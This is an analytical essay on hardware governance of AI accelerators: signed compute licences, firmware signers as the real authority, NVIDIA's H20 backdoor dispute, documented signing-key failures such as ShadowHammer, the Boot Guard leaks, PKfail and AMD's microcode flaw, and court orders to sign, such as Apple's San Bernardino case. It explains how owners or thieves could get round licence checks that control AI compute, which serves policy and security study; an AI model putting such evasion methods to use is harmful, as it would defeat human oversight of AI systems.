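*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) names an escrow agent as a possible holder of a key that controls AI hardware. In its proposed scheme, the people affected by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, periodically decide whether it may keep running. Supporters and objectors contribute amounts of a special currency. The scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that many small contributions count for more than one large one. In the paper's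 example, five supporters give 4 each and score (5 × √4)<sup>2</sup> = 100, while a single objector gives 36 and scores 36, so the AI agent may run even though the objector gave more than all the supporters together.

The decision takes effect through a signed licence that contains a computing budget and an end date. The hardware halts when the budget is used up or the date passes. Whoever holds the licence-signing key could ignore the decision and issue or withhold licences at will, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the keyholder is the real governance authority. They suggest that a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives hold the key, and they treat this choice as a basic assumption of the scheme rather than a technical detail.

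By the same reasoning, the firmware signer has the final say in Petrie's 2024 design, whoever holds the licence key. Chandra and colleagues would also cap each budget with a programmable layer on the accelerator, and they describe the cap as a property of the silicon. If that layer accepts updates, as in Petrie and Aarne's version, whoever approves the updates could raise the cap unless the designers fixed it in hardware.

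### Three objections

Vendors already hold this power and use it for ordinary patches. One objection is therefore that a licence check gives them nothing new, since owners have accepted signed firmware for years. This is largely right, and Ford made the same point. A vendor could already sign firmware that stops an ungoverned chip, so critics of chip governance should not count the whole power as a drawback of governance. But a governance rule makes the power easier to use. The code for halting the chip is already there and tested, so cutting a licence term from three months to two weeks may mean changing one number. The rule also gives governments a reason to ask for changes and may put pressure on owners to install them.

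The second objection is that an update the owner may decline is not access, because exceptional access works without the user's cooperation. The objection holds if the owner loses little by refusing. An owner who can run last year's firmware indefinitely can veto new restrictions. But if the regulator renews 90-day licences only for chips with current firmware, the owner can refuse for at most 90 days. Clipper was also optional, since nobody had to buy one, but people still regarded it as exceptional access because buyers had no say in whether the key was later released.

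The owner's freedom to decline also gives the regulator no protection, since owners will gladly install an update that loosens a rule.

The third objection is that a visible, documented power is not a backdoor. James Comey, then director of the FBI, made this argument when he said that the bureau wanted a "front door" with clear legal guidance (quoted in Abelson and colleagues). Some definitions of a backdoor require secrecy, and a published signing arrangement does not meet them. But usage varies. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Back Doors*, a list kept by free-software campaigners, calls Windows Update a "universal" back door, although Microsoft makes no secret of it. The term exceptional access avoids this dispute because it does not imply secrecy. Openness does help buyers, who can consider a known power before they choose a chip. But it does not stop a thief from using the key, and a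 public description of the power does not show an owner when somebody has used it.

### NVIDIA's denial and the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology, TRT World (2025) reported. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told the company to explain the "backdoor security risks" and submit documents. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". CPO Magazine's *Nvidia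 Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position that its GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. His argument is serious. The same processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could cause harm far beyond AI development. An owner could not remove a switch wired into the chip, and nobody could guarantee that only the right people would use it. Reber cited Clipper as evidence that a deliberate access mechanism weakens security and drives customers away. He also rejected the comparison with remote wiping on smartphones, which is an optional feature that the user controls.

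NVIDIA's denial that it has built-in means of remote control can be true and still leave the signer's power unchanged. A signing key is not a switch in the chip, and the vendor does not need a remote connection if the owner installs the update. Documents about the H20's current firmware could help the Chinese regulator check the denial, but could not establish what a later signed version would do. For that, the regulator would have to ask who can sign an update and whether a Chinese customer can refuse it.

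NVIDIA praised the industry's quick response to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws. Part of the fix for Spectre was new microcode, low-level processor code that chip makers sign, so a vendor that gave up signed updates altogether could not make such repairs. But NVIDIA also holds that good security uses several layers, so that no single weak point can compromise or shut down a system. By that standard, a signing key that one person could use alone would be a flaw, even if the vendor used it only for patches.

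The statement also endorses timely patching "with the user's knowledge and consent", and an owner can judge any update by those two conditions. An update meets both if the release notes state that the licence term has changed and the owner can keep the old version without losing security fixes or the use of the chip. If the vendor puts the same change in a driver package without mentioning it, the owner consents to the package without knowing about the new rule. If the owner reads about the change but installs it only because the chip would otherwise stop, the owner has knowledge but little real choice.

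## Stolen keys, hijacked signing and broken checks

An owner's knowledge and consent offer little protection if the device accepts an update that the vendor never meant to approve. This can happen in three ways. Attackers can misuse the vendor's signing process to get a malicious file properly signed. They can obtain the signing key and sign any file on their own machines. Or the device's signature check may have a fault that lets it accept files that were not signed with the key. Government orders to sign are different because the vendor knows what it is signing.

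These failures differ most in what the vendor can do afterwards. It can remove an intruder from its signing system, but it cannot take back a copied key, and it can fix a faulty check only if an update can replace or override the checking code. The best-documented cases come from PCs and servers. Their firmware signing works much as it does on AI accelerators, and researchers have examined it far more.

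### ShadowHammer

ASUS Live Update is a Windows program that comes with most ASUS computers and fetches new drivers, applications and start-up firmware. Attackers used it to distribute malware from June to November 2018, according to CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019). The first public notice of the attack, quoted in Schneier's *Malware Installed in Asus Computers through Hacked Update Process* (2019), named two official ASUS servers as the source of the files. The files also had valid ASUS signatures, so the ordinary update procedure gave users no warning.

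Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the attack, worked out that the attackers had taken a genuine ASUS program from March 2015 and overwritten part of it with their own code, without changing its size. This made its signature invalid, so they had to get the file signed again. They used two ASUS certificates, which tie a public key to a company's name. One expired at the start of August 2018, in the middle of the campaign, and the attackers continued with the other.

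Kaspersky could not establish how the attackers had signed their files with ASUS's certificates. ASUS signed other releases with a third certificate, of a stricter type that sets hardware requirements for its holder. The attackers never used that one, and Kaspersky believed they had no access to the signing device. Most likely they had copied the less protected keys or taken over a machine on ASUS's network where those keys were installed. ShadowHammer may therefore have been a key theft as well as a misuse of ASUS's signing process. The better-guarded key seems to have stayed safe, but that did not protect users, because Windows also accepted the weaker certificates.

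The malicious code ran on every computer that installed it but acted on very few. It read the MAC addresses of the computer's network adapters, identifiers meant to be unique to each adapter, and compared their hashes with a list inside the file. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise it wrote a small settings file and did nothing more that a user would notice. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples, in 14 different lists of eight to 307 entries. Many machines share certain addresses, such as that of a VMware virtual adapter, so for these the attackers also required a match on a second address. Kaspersky never learned who the targets were or how the attackers had collected their addresses.

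Estimates of the number of computers affected vary widely:

- Kaspersky found the code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its own users. Axios' *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* points out that this figure covers only systems that Kaspersky's software protects.
- CERT-EU gave researchers' estimate of roughly 500,000 Windows computers.
- Kaspersky's own estimate was about 1 million people, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Snuck Backdoors Into ASUS Software Updates, Infecting Thousands*. Windows Central's *Hackers used ASUS update software to add back doors to PCs worldwide* put Kaspersky's estimate at possibly upwards of one million.

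These figures count every machine that received the update, whether or not the attackers went further on it. Such narrow targeting is hard to detect with ordinary testing. If the 600 addresses had belonged to 600 separate computers among 500,000, a tester watching 100 randomly chosen computers would have had only about an 11% chance of including a target.

A few users did notice something odd. In June 2018 one Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. When another user reported something similar in September, ASUS's account suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky discovered the altered updater on 29 January 2019 and met ASUS two days later. The next day, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Update tools since the start of 2018, none of which was infected. An auditor who checked only the vendor's archive would have found nothing wrong.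 The evidence was in the copies users had received, which is one argument for a public log of signed updates.

By then the attackers had shut the operation down, and Kaspersky saw no immediate risk of new infections. ASUS released version 3.6.8 of Live Update with extra verification, and security software could remove the malicious files. Nothing could recover any data the second program had already taken. The two certificates were hard to revoke because ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after Kaspersky's report, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

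ASUS did not issue a formal vulnerability record for the tampered software, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), until December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In the catalogue entry, reproduced by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), CISA set a deadline of 7 January 2026 for action and told users to stop using the product because it might no longer be supported. The vulnerability record cites ASUS's 2019 notice, so it appears to document the old campaign rather than a new one.

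### The other companies, and what carries over to chips

While searching for similar code, Kaspersky found signed malware from three other Asian vendors, including the South Korean games company Zepetto and the Thai company Electronics Extreme. Attackers had inserted the malicious code before signing. Kaspersky found an altered copy of Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces of code into a finished program. When building one particular program, the altered linker substituted a malicious library for a standard one. A developer could therefore start from clean source code and unknowingly sign an infected program. Kaspersky suspected that another games company, a conglomerate and a pharmaceutical company, all in South Korea, were also victims.

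ShadowHammer was easier to find and clean up because it compromised a Windows updater rather than chip firmware. Antivirus software could read the malicious file on the disk, and ASUS could replace the updater without touching any hardware. Firmware is harder to inspect. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), most security monitoring software cannot inspect much of a PC's start-up firmware, and the processors inside an accelerator are even more closed.

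The same targeting method would work just as well on chips, using serial numbers. If an update dropped the licence check on only 600 listed chips, tests on any other chip would pass, so a regulator would need someone to examine the code itself. The regulator should also ask about the least protected key that a chip accepts, since the attackers who compromised ASUS apparently never needed the best protected one. The altered linker shows why protecting the key is not enough if nobody checks the tools that build the firmware.

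### Boot Guard keys from three suppliers

Intel Boot Guard checks a PC's start-up firmware before it runs. It uses two keys in sequence, and whether a computer maker can recover from a leak depends on which key leaked.

1. During manufacture, the computer maker burns a hash of its main public key into fuses.
2. The matching private key signs a "Key Manifest", which contains the hash of a second public key.
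3. The second private key signs a "Boot Policy Manifest", which contains the hash of the first block of start-up code.
4. When the computer starts, code signed by Intel checks each of these links before that block may run.

If only the second key leaks, the maker can publish firmware with a new Key Manifest that names a replacement. The computer must also refuse the old manifest, or a thief could put it back. If the main key leaks, the thief can write a new Key Manifest that the computer will accept as the maker's, because it matches the hash still held in the fuses.

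In autumn 2022, a GitHub account named LCFCASD published about 6 gigabytes of start-up firmware material from LC/FC, a supplier to Lenovo. Nobody has established whether the leak was deliberate. *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), an analysis by the firmware security company Binarly, found both Boot Guard private keys for four product lines and described Boot Guard on those products as "compromised forever". Binarly also found that Lenovo used the same key for both manifests on some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre computers, which removes the benefit of having two keys.

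By July 2023 Binarly had confirmed that products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel used the leaked keys. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, put the total at 47 products. Binarly had at first found no device on the market that used the keys and thought they were probably for development only.

The leak at MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, was larger. In April 2023 the ransomware group Money Message attacked the company, and it later released source code and private keys from the 1.5 terabytes it had taken. Matrosov and Pagani counted four Boot Guard keys affecting 116 MSI devices and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. (Binarly's figure for Boot Guard in 2023 was 166 products.)

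According to Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), another key in the MSI leak could sign some firmware, as well as tokens that open the computer maker's parts of the system to a debugger. Binarly read Intel's documentation as suggesting that this key was more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. Binarly found the key on devices from five other brands, including HP and Lenovo, but cautioned that it might be left over from development and that finished hardware ought to reject it. Binarly also compared MSI's public firmware images with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code.

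It was not always clear who had generated a key or where else it was used. Binarly suspected that Intel was generating keys for several computer makers, because it had found the same leaked LC/FC key on Intel and Supermicro devices. According to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*, Intel replied that MSI would have generated the Boot Guard keys in the MSI leak. Early reports said this leak also affected Supermicro, but in PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*, the company said that, based on its current review, its products were not affected. When auditors ask a vendor who holds a key, they should therefore also ask who generated it and which other companies' products accept it.

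Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for several other brands, left both Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download, so obtaining them did not require a break-in. Thierry Laurion reported the leak to Binarly in March 2025. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 affected firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops, the newest from February 2025. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package but had not announced a public fix by mid-October, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

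Anyone with these keys can sign altered start-up firmware that Boot Guard will accept. To attack somebody else's PC, they must also write to its flash memory, either in person or through privileged software. That requirement gives PC users some protection, but it would do little to protect a governance rule, because the chip's owner is the person most likely to want the rule gone and already has the machine.

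### Test keys in finished products

UEFI Secure Boot is a later check that controls which start-up software a PC may load once its own firmware is running. Its top key is the Platform Key. Whoever holds the private half can enrol other keys and so change the list of signers.

American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many computer makers, included sample Platform Keys for testing. The keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", but makers shipped products with the keys anyway. One of the private keys leaked. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a news report that someone working for several US device makers put it on GitHub in December 2022, protected by a four-character password. In slides from October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani date the publication to January 2023 and say the files stayed up until a takedown request that June.

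Binarly noticed the problem in 2024 and named it PKfail. The first reports listed more than 200 affected models. Matrosov and Pagani later searched 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found 22 different test keys. About 10% of the images used one. Users of a free checking service uploaded another 13,125 images, and 1,380 had untrusted keys. According to Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), the affected devices included servers, cash machines and voting machines.

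The label had no effect because the firmware never read it. The firmware compared keys with its local list and did not check whether a certificate was meant for production. AMI told the CERT Coordination Center that it provides test keys for development, not manufacturing. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor, said every independent firmware vendor has had a customer who failed to replace the test keys. A simple automated search for these keys before release would have caught the mistake.

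PKfail was easier to repair than the Boot Guard leaks because an update can replace the Platform Key. Computer makers released new firmware, and Microsoft and its partners published a tool that installs a different key. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no newly released firmware with the problem in 2025. But older machines depend on their makers' support, and Intel said it no longer supported its affected products.

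A similar test key turned up in the management controllers of some Supermicro servers. Nobody has shown that this key leaked. Supermicro rejected the report and said that it protected the test key as well as its production keys. Months later, Binarly found that the latest firmware still used the key. An operator with accelerators in such a server would have to rely on Supermicro's assurance that the key is well protected.

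### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

Early in 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole many files from NVIDIA and leaked some of them, including two of the company's code-signing certificates with their keys. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015, even after they had expired, as Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) explains. This exception covered the NVIDIA certificate that expired in 2014.

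Within days, researchers found malware that looked like genuine NVIDIA software. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) quoted a security consultant who expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list soon. Until then, administrators could write their own rules to block them. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described one of the certificates as revoked and noted that revocation comes only after someone notices malware and alerts Microsoft.

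Revocation did not end the misuse. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, has a detection rule for programs that were signed with the leaked certificate after the theft. The rule had matched 45 times by March 2026, and the latest match was more than four years after the leak. Each match shows that somebody submitted a sample but does not show that Windows ran it.

NVIDIA used these certificates to sign Windows programs and drivers, and none of this coverage concerns the keys that its GPUs use to check firmware. The case is still relevant to chip governance because NVIDIA is the leading maker of AI accelerators, and because an exception for old software kept an expired key useful to thieves. A chip that accepts old firmware for compatibility could have the same weakness.

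### Why revocation can fail

A chip identifies its vendor only by the vendor's key. A thief with a copy can therefore send messages that the chip accepts as the vendor's, including messages about which key to trust next. If the factory fixed one public key in read-only memory or fuses and provided no spare, the vendor cannot replace it. The key is made permanent because a thief could also use any software method the vendor had for changing it. Because such keys cannot be replaced, Matrosov and Pagani still found new firmware in 2025 that relied on Boot Guard keys from the earlier leaks.

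Spare keys, such as those on Caliptra's fixed list, help if the vendor stores them separately, but if they were all in the same stolen archive, the list is no better than a single key. The vendor also has to get owners to install firmware signed with a spare key before cancelling the stolen one, or chips still running the old firmware won't start. Chips that never receive the new firmware will keep accepting the stolen key.

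Sometimes revoking a key or certificate would do too much damage. Revoking ASUS's two certificates would have cast doubt on 3,000 good files. Microsoft faces a larger version of this problem with the key it uses to sign other companies' start-up software. Matrosov and Pagani describe a flawed program signed with that key, which an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot on any PC that trusts the key. The same key signs shim, a small program that lets Linux start on PCs with Secure Boot enabled. Revoking the key could stop many Linux machines from starting, so it is more practical to block the one flawed program by its hash.

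A list of blocked programs protects only the devices that receive it. In July 2024, Microsoft added entries to its list to block known ways around Secure Boot, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body whose list other vendors used, did not add them to its own. For about six months, devices that relied on the Forum's list were unprotected against these publicly known flaws.

The more devices share a key, the more need updating if it leaks. Between 2021 and 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found seven different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware and 178 in Lenovo's. Using more keys reduces the harm from each leak but creates more places where one can happen. For governed accelerators, there is a good case for at least one key per product generation, so that a single theft cannot free every chip the vendor has ever sold.

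All these PC repairs also depend on the owner being willing to install them. A laptop owner whose Platform Key has leaked has good reason to install the fix, because the leak exposes the laptop to attack. The owner of a governed accelerator may benefit from the leak, because firmware signed with the stolen key could run without a licence. Such an owner would not install an update that cancels the key, and refusing to renew the licence would not stop the altered firmware from running. If the stolen key is also fixed in hardware, the regulator could only have the chips replaced or count them as ungoverned. It might still identify them through attestation reports, unless the thief also got the keys that certify device identities.

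### AMD's faulty microcode check

Nobody had to steal a key to defeat the signature check on AMD's processors. AMD signs its patches to microcode, the processor's low-level code. The signature covers a hash of the patch, so the check is only as good as the hash function H. If somebody can make a second file *m′* with the same hash as a genuine file *m*, then

H(*m′*) = H(*m*), and so Verify(public key, H(*m′*), σ) = yes

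with AMD's old signature σ. A sound hash function would prevent this.

AMD's processors checked microcode patches using CMAC, a function unsuited to the purpose. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the explanation from the Google researchers who found the flaw. CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key, and it does not work as a secure hash against someone who knows that key. Every processor that checks patches this way has to contain the key, so extracting it from one processor would expose all the others that share it. AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth. The researchers forged both patches and substitutes for AMD's public key that the processor accepted as genuine.

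An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to exploit the flaw. A cloud company has those rights on its own servers, and AMD's SEV-SNP feature is meant to protect customers' data even from that company. Google warned in an advisory, archived on the oss-sec mailing list, that the flaw could defeat this protection. The owner of a governed chip is in a similar position, with full control of a machine that is supposed to enforce somebody else's rule. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces AMD's statement that it had received no reports of a real attack.

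Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December. In January 2025, before the official disclosure, ASUS mentioned the fix in the release notes for a test version of its firmware, SecurityWeek reported. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February, and Google released the technical details on 5 March. In April, AMD added its fifth-generation Zen processors to the list of affected products.

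AMD repaired the check by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. A separate security processor on the chip installs the new routine before the main processor cores can load a patch, so an attacker cannot load one under the old routine. The repair was possible because AMD could override the old routine at start-up. If the whole check had been in read-only memory with no override, AMD would have had to replace the processors.

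Each computer maker still had to distribute the repair, because it requires new start-up firmware. Ubuntu's user guide *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update alone cannot complete it. Machines with old firmware cannot load AMD's newer microcode and must stay on the last compatible version, from October 2025. They miss later security fixes, which gives most owners a good reason to update their firmware.

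Some owners choose to leave the flaw unpatched. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes researchers who use unpatched AMD machines to write and study their own microcode. Their purpose is harmless, but an owner trying to avoid a licence check could keep a vulnerable accelerator unpatched in the same way. AMD's customers can at least have their virtual machines request an attestation report to confirm that a server has the fix before trusting it with data.

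### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives judgments of what four safeguards would have done if the companies had used them. "Stopped" means the attacker could not have produced an acceptable file, "exposed" means outsiders would have had a good chance of noticing, and "missed" means the safeguard would have made no difference at the time. A second signer is the simplest form of k-of-n signing, and its value depends on how independently that signer works. The log column assumes that devices refuse updates missing from the log.

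| Case | Signing key locked in hardware | Second, independent signer | Public log of signed updates | Spare keys and working revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHammer at ASUS | Stopped a copied key; missed misuse of a signing machine | Stopped, if the signer compared the file with ASUS's real release | Exposed | Missed, but easier to clean up |
| Altered build tools at games companies | Missed | Stopped only if the signer rebuilt the program with clean tools | Missed at first, but kept a copy for investigators | Missed, but easier to clean up |
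| LC/FC, MSI and Clevo Boot Guard keys | Stopped | Stopped, unless both signers' keys leaked together | Exposed | Missed the leak, but made repair possible |
| PKfail | Stopped only if makers had replaced the test key | Stopped, unless the second key was a test key too | Exposed, if somebody looked for test keys | Missed for years; updates could then replace the key |
| NVIDIA's certificates | Stopped | Stopped | Exposed | Missed the first malware; Windows' exception for old drivers delayed the remedy |
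| AMD's microcode check | Missed | Missed, if both signatures relied on the same faulty hash | Missed, if the log relied on the same faulty hash | Missed; AMD had to replace the check itself |

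## Government orders to sign

Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module would have prevented the leaks at MSI and Clevo, but it does not protect against a court order. The vendor's lawyers pass the order to the release team, engineers test the firmware, two executives approve it, and the module signs it without releasing the key. Internal controls do not stop this because they are designed to catch people who act without the company's permission, and the company has approved the signing, however reluctantly.

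An order to sign firmware is in some respects less serious than theft of the signing key. The vendor knows what it signed, it can usually ask a court to set the order aside, and the order may cover only one device. But the vendor cannot fix the problem afterwards. Revoking the key would not help, since the government could seek the same order for the new key, and a secrecy requirement may stop the vendor from warning its customers. Adding approvers inside the company does not help either, because the same court can command all of them, though requiring approvers in several countries might.

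### The order to Apple

The best-documented attempt to compel a signature involved the work phone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, an iPhone 5C, and Farook's employer, the county, owned it and consented. Nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed waits of up to an hour after several wrong guesses, and it might have erased its data after ten.

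On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help. She acted under the All Writs Act, a law dating from 1789 that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple was to give the FBI a signed software file, or some equivalent, that would:

1. bypass or disable the automatic erasure;
2. let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
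3. add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed.

The hardware needed about 80 milliseconds for each guess, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The file was to run from the phone's working memory and leave the installed system and the user's data unchanged. Apple could keep the phone and the file on its own premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely. Apple had five business days to object.

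*Declaration of Stacey Perino* (Perino, 2016) explained to the court why the FBI could not do this alone. Perino, an electronics engineer at the bureau, pointed out that only the phone could decrypt its data, because the encryption key depended on an identifier that existed nowhere else. The FBI therefore had to guess passcodes on the phone, using software that the phone would run. Open-source tools could already bypass the erasure and the delays on older iPhones. Even if someone had updated them for the newer system, the phone would not have run them without Apple's signature.

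The judge wanted a file that would work on this phone and no other, and Apple's normal update procedure already provided for that. As Perino describes it, a phone that is about to install software sends an Apple server three things: hashes of the components, a 64-bit identifier set at manufacture, and a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The server signs them together. In simplified form,

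σ = Sign(Apple's signing key, component hashes ‖ device identifier ‖ nonce)

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. The phone installs the software only if the signature is valid and the identifier and nonce are its own. Anyone who edited the file to name another phone would invalidate the signature.

Tying the signed software to one phone's identifier protects other phones if the file leaks, but not from further orders, since Apple could sign the same software for a second phone by changing the identifier. Apple's critics and supporters both understood this. The Manhattan district attorney said at the time that his office held 175 phones it could not open. A vendor whose servers already sign every installation separately would also struggle to argue that an order for one device was technically impractical.

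### Apple's objections and the end of the case

Apple asked the court on 25 February to cancel the order. It argued in part that Congress had already decided how far companies must help investigators. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible but bars agencies from dictating the design of equipment. Apple said a court could not use a general law from 1789 to add duties that Congress had left out.

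Apple also relied on *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order for a telephone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Courts have since considered how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it is, and whether the government needs its help. Apple said it had no connection with Farook's crime and no longer owned the phone. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple manager, estimated that six to ten people would need two to four weeks to write and test the software. Apple also objected on constitutional grounds, chiefly that software is speech and that the government may not force anyone to write it.

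Prosecutors replied on 10 March that Apple was not a bystander, because it had designed the phone and written the software that blocked the search. This argument would apply equally to any chip vendor whose products reject everyone else's firmware. Because only the vendor can sign firmware for these chips, the government would have a stronger claim that it needs the vendor's help.

In a footnote to the same reply, prosecutors wrote that the FBI could not alter the phone's software without Apple's source code and signing key. They said they had not demanded these because they thought Apple would like that even less, but that if Apple preferred to hand them over instead, doing so might take less of its programmers' time.

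No court ruled on Apple's objections. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and Judge Pym vacated the order at its request.

A magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, did decide a similar question while the California case was under way. On 29 February he refused to order Apple to open a drug suspect's iPhone. Apple could extract data from that phone's older system without writing new software, so the burden was much lighter than in California, but he still held that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order. Prosecutors asked a higher judge to review the decision, then dropped the request in April after someone gave them the passcode. Orenstein's reasoning does not bind other courts, and no appellate court has settled whether the Act can compel a company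 to sign software.

### Lavabit and the demand for a key

The footnote about Apple's signing key cited the case of Lavabit, a small email provider in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record information about one customer's messages, but not their content. A badly redacted court file later revealed that the customer was Edward Snowden. Lavabit protected the connections of its roughly 400,000 customers with a single private key, and in July a court ordered the company to hand over that key. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied 11 pages of tiny print that the FBI called illegible. The court fined the company $5,000 a day until Levison gave up a usable copy two days later. He then closed the service.

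A federal appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not properly raised its objections in the lower court. The court did not decide whether the government was entitled to the key, so the case supports a demand for a signing key less than prosecutors implied. The case also shows how an investigation of one person can end with the government holding a key that affects everyone who uses a service. GoDaddy, which had issued Lavabit's security certificate, had already revoked it in October 2013, when unsealed court papers revealed that the government had the key. A vendor whose public key is fixed in a chip's fuses has no certificate issuer that can revoke it.

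### Writing code, signing it and surrendering the key

The Apple and Lavabit disputes together suggest three different orders that a chip vendor might receive.

| Order | Work for the vendor | Limit on later use | Who knows of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new firmware and sign it | Days to months | Vendor signs only the file named in the order | Vendor and government |
| Sign a file that the government supplies | Minutes, or longer if the vendor tests the file | As above | Vendor and government |
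| Hand over the signing key | Little, unless the hardware prevents copying | The government's own rules | Government alone |

Much of Apple's case depended on having to write software. Neuenschwander estimated that the job would take between 12 and 40 person-weeks, whereas a machine produces a signature in well under a second. An order to sign finished code would therefore weaken the argument about burden. It would also weaken the argument about speech, since the company's programmers would not have to express anything in code. Prosecutors might have presented such an order by pointing to the open-source tools that Perino described and arguing that other people had already written most of the software and only the signature was missing.

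Apple could still have argued that signing software it disagreed with would be a forced endorsement, because the signature identifies the software to every device as Apple's. Courts might accept that argument or might treat the signature as a purely technical step. A faulty image might leave a customer's hardware unusable, so a vendor could also insist on testing code it did not write, which would take time.

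Governments can rarely supply finished firmware for an accelerator themselves, because they lack the source code, the build tools and much of the hardware documentation. But if the firmware already contains a governance rule, a government can order the vendor to change that rule rather than write new software. An engineer might need only an afternoon to shorten the licence term for one customer's chips from three months to two weeks, so the vendor could hardly claim that the order would take weeks of work. A governance rule in firmware therefore makes the signer easier to compel, because most of the labour that a court would weigh against the order is already done.

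The key is the most dangerous thing for a vendor to surrender, because its holder can sign any number of files without another order and without telling the vendor. A hardware security module that never releases its key offers some protection, because the government would have to come back for each signature and the vendor could object each time.

### American, British and Chinese powers

None of the laws in the table was written for firmware on AI accelerators, and how far each applies is partly guesswork.

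| Law | What officials can require | Main limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Help in carrying out another court order, such as a search warrant | A judge must find the help justified and not too burdensome | In force; reach over signing unsettled |
| US Export Control Reform Act 2018 | Conditions on licences to export chips or software | Covers exports and related transactions | In force, with no expiry date |
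| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Technical capabilities that help carry out surveillance warrants | Minister must find the notice necessary and proportionate; a judicial commissioner must approve it | In force, as amended in 2024 |
| UK Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 | Disclosure of protected information, or of a key to it | Exempts keys used only for signatures | In force |
| China's National Intelligence Law 2017 | Support and cooperation with intelligence work | Officials must act according to law; no independent approval of each request | In force, as amended in 2018 |
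| China's Cybersecurity Law 2017 | Technical support for police and state security from network operators | Request must concern national security or a criminal investigation | In force, with amendments from January 2026 |

In the United States, a court can use the All Writs Act only to support some other proceeding. A warrant to copy data from a running accelerator might qualify, or one to find smuggled chips. In 2021 a court authorised the FBI to delete malicious files that hackers had left on hundreds of private email servers, mostly without asking the owners first. The FBI used the hackers' own access and needed no vendor's signature, but the case suggests that judges may approve changes to equipment as well as searches of it. A chip vendor might also find CALEA less useful than Apple did, because its ban on dictating designs covers telecommunications equipment and services, and a data-centre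 accelerator may be neither.

Export law gives American officials more practical influence than the courts do. The Commerce Department can make an export licence conditional on the chip carrying a certain firmware rule. A vendor that refuses breaks no order but cannot make the sale. The department can also stop a vendor from supplying updates. When it restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, it had to issue a temporary licence so that American companies could keep providing software for existing Huawei phones. It let that licence lapse in August 2020. A chip that needs regular updates to keep working would stop if a similar restriction blocked them, even if nobody had ordered the vendor to sign hostile firmware.

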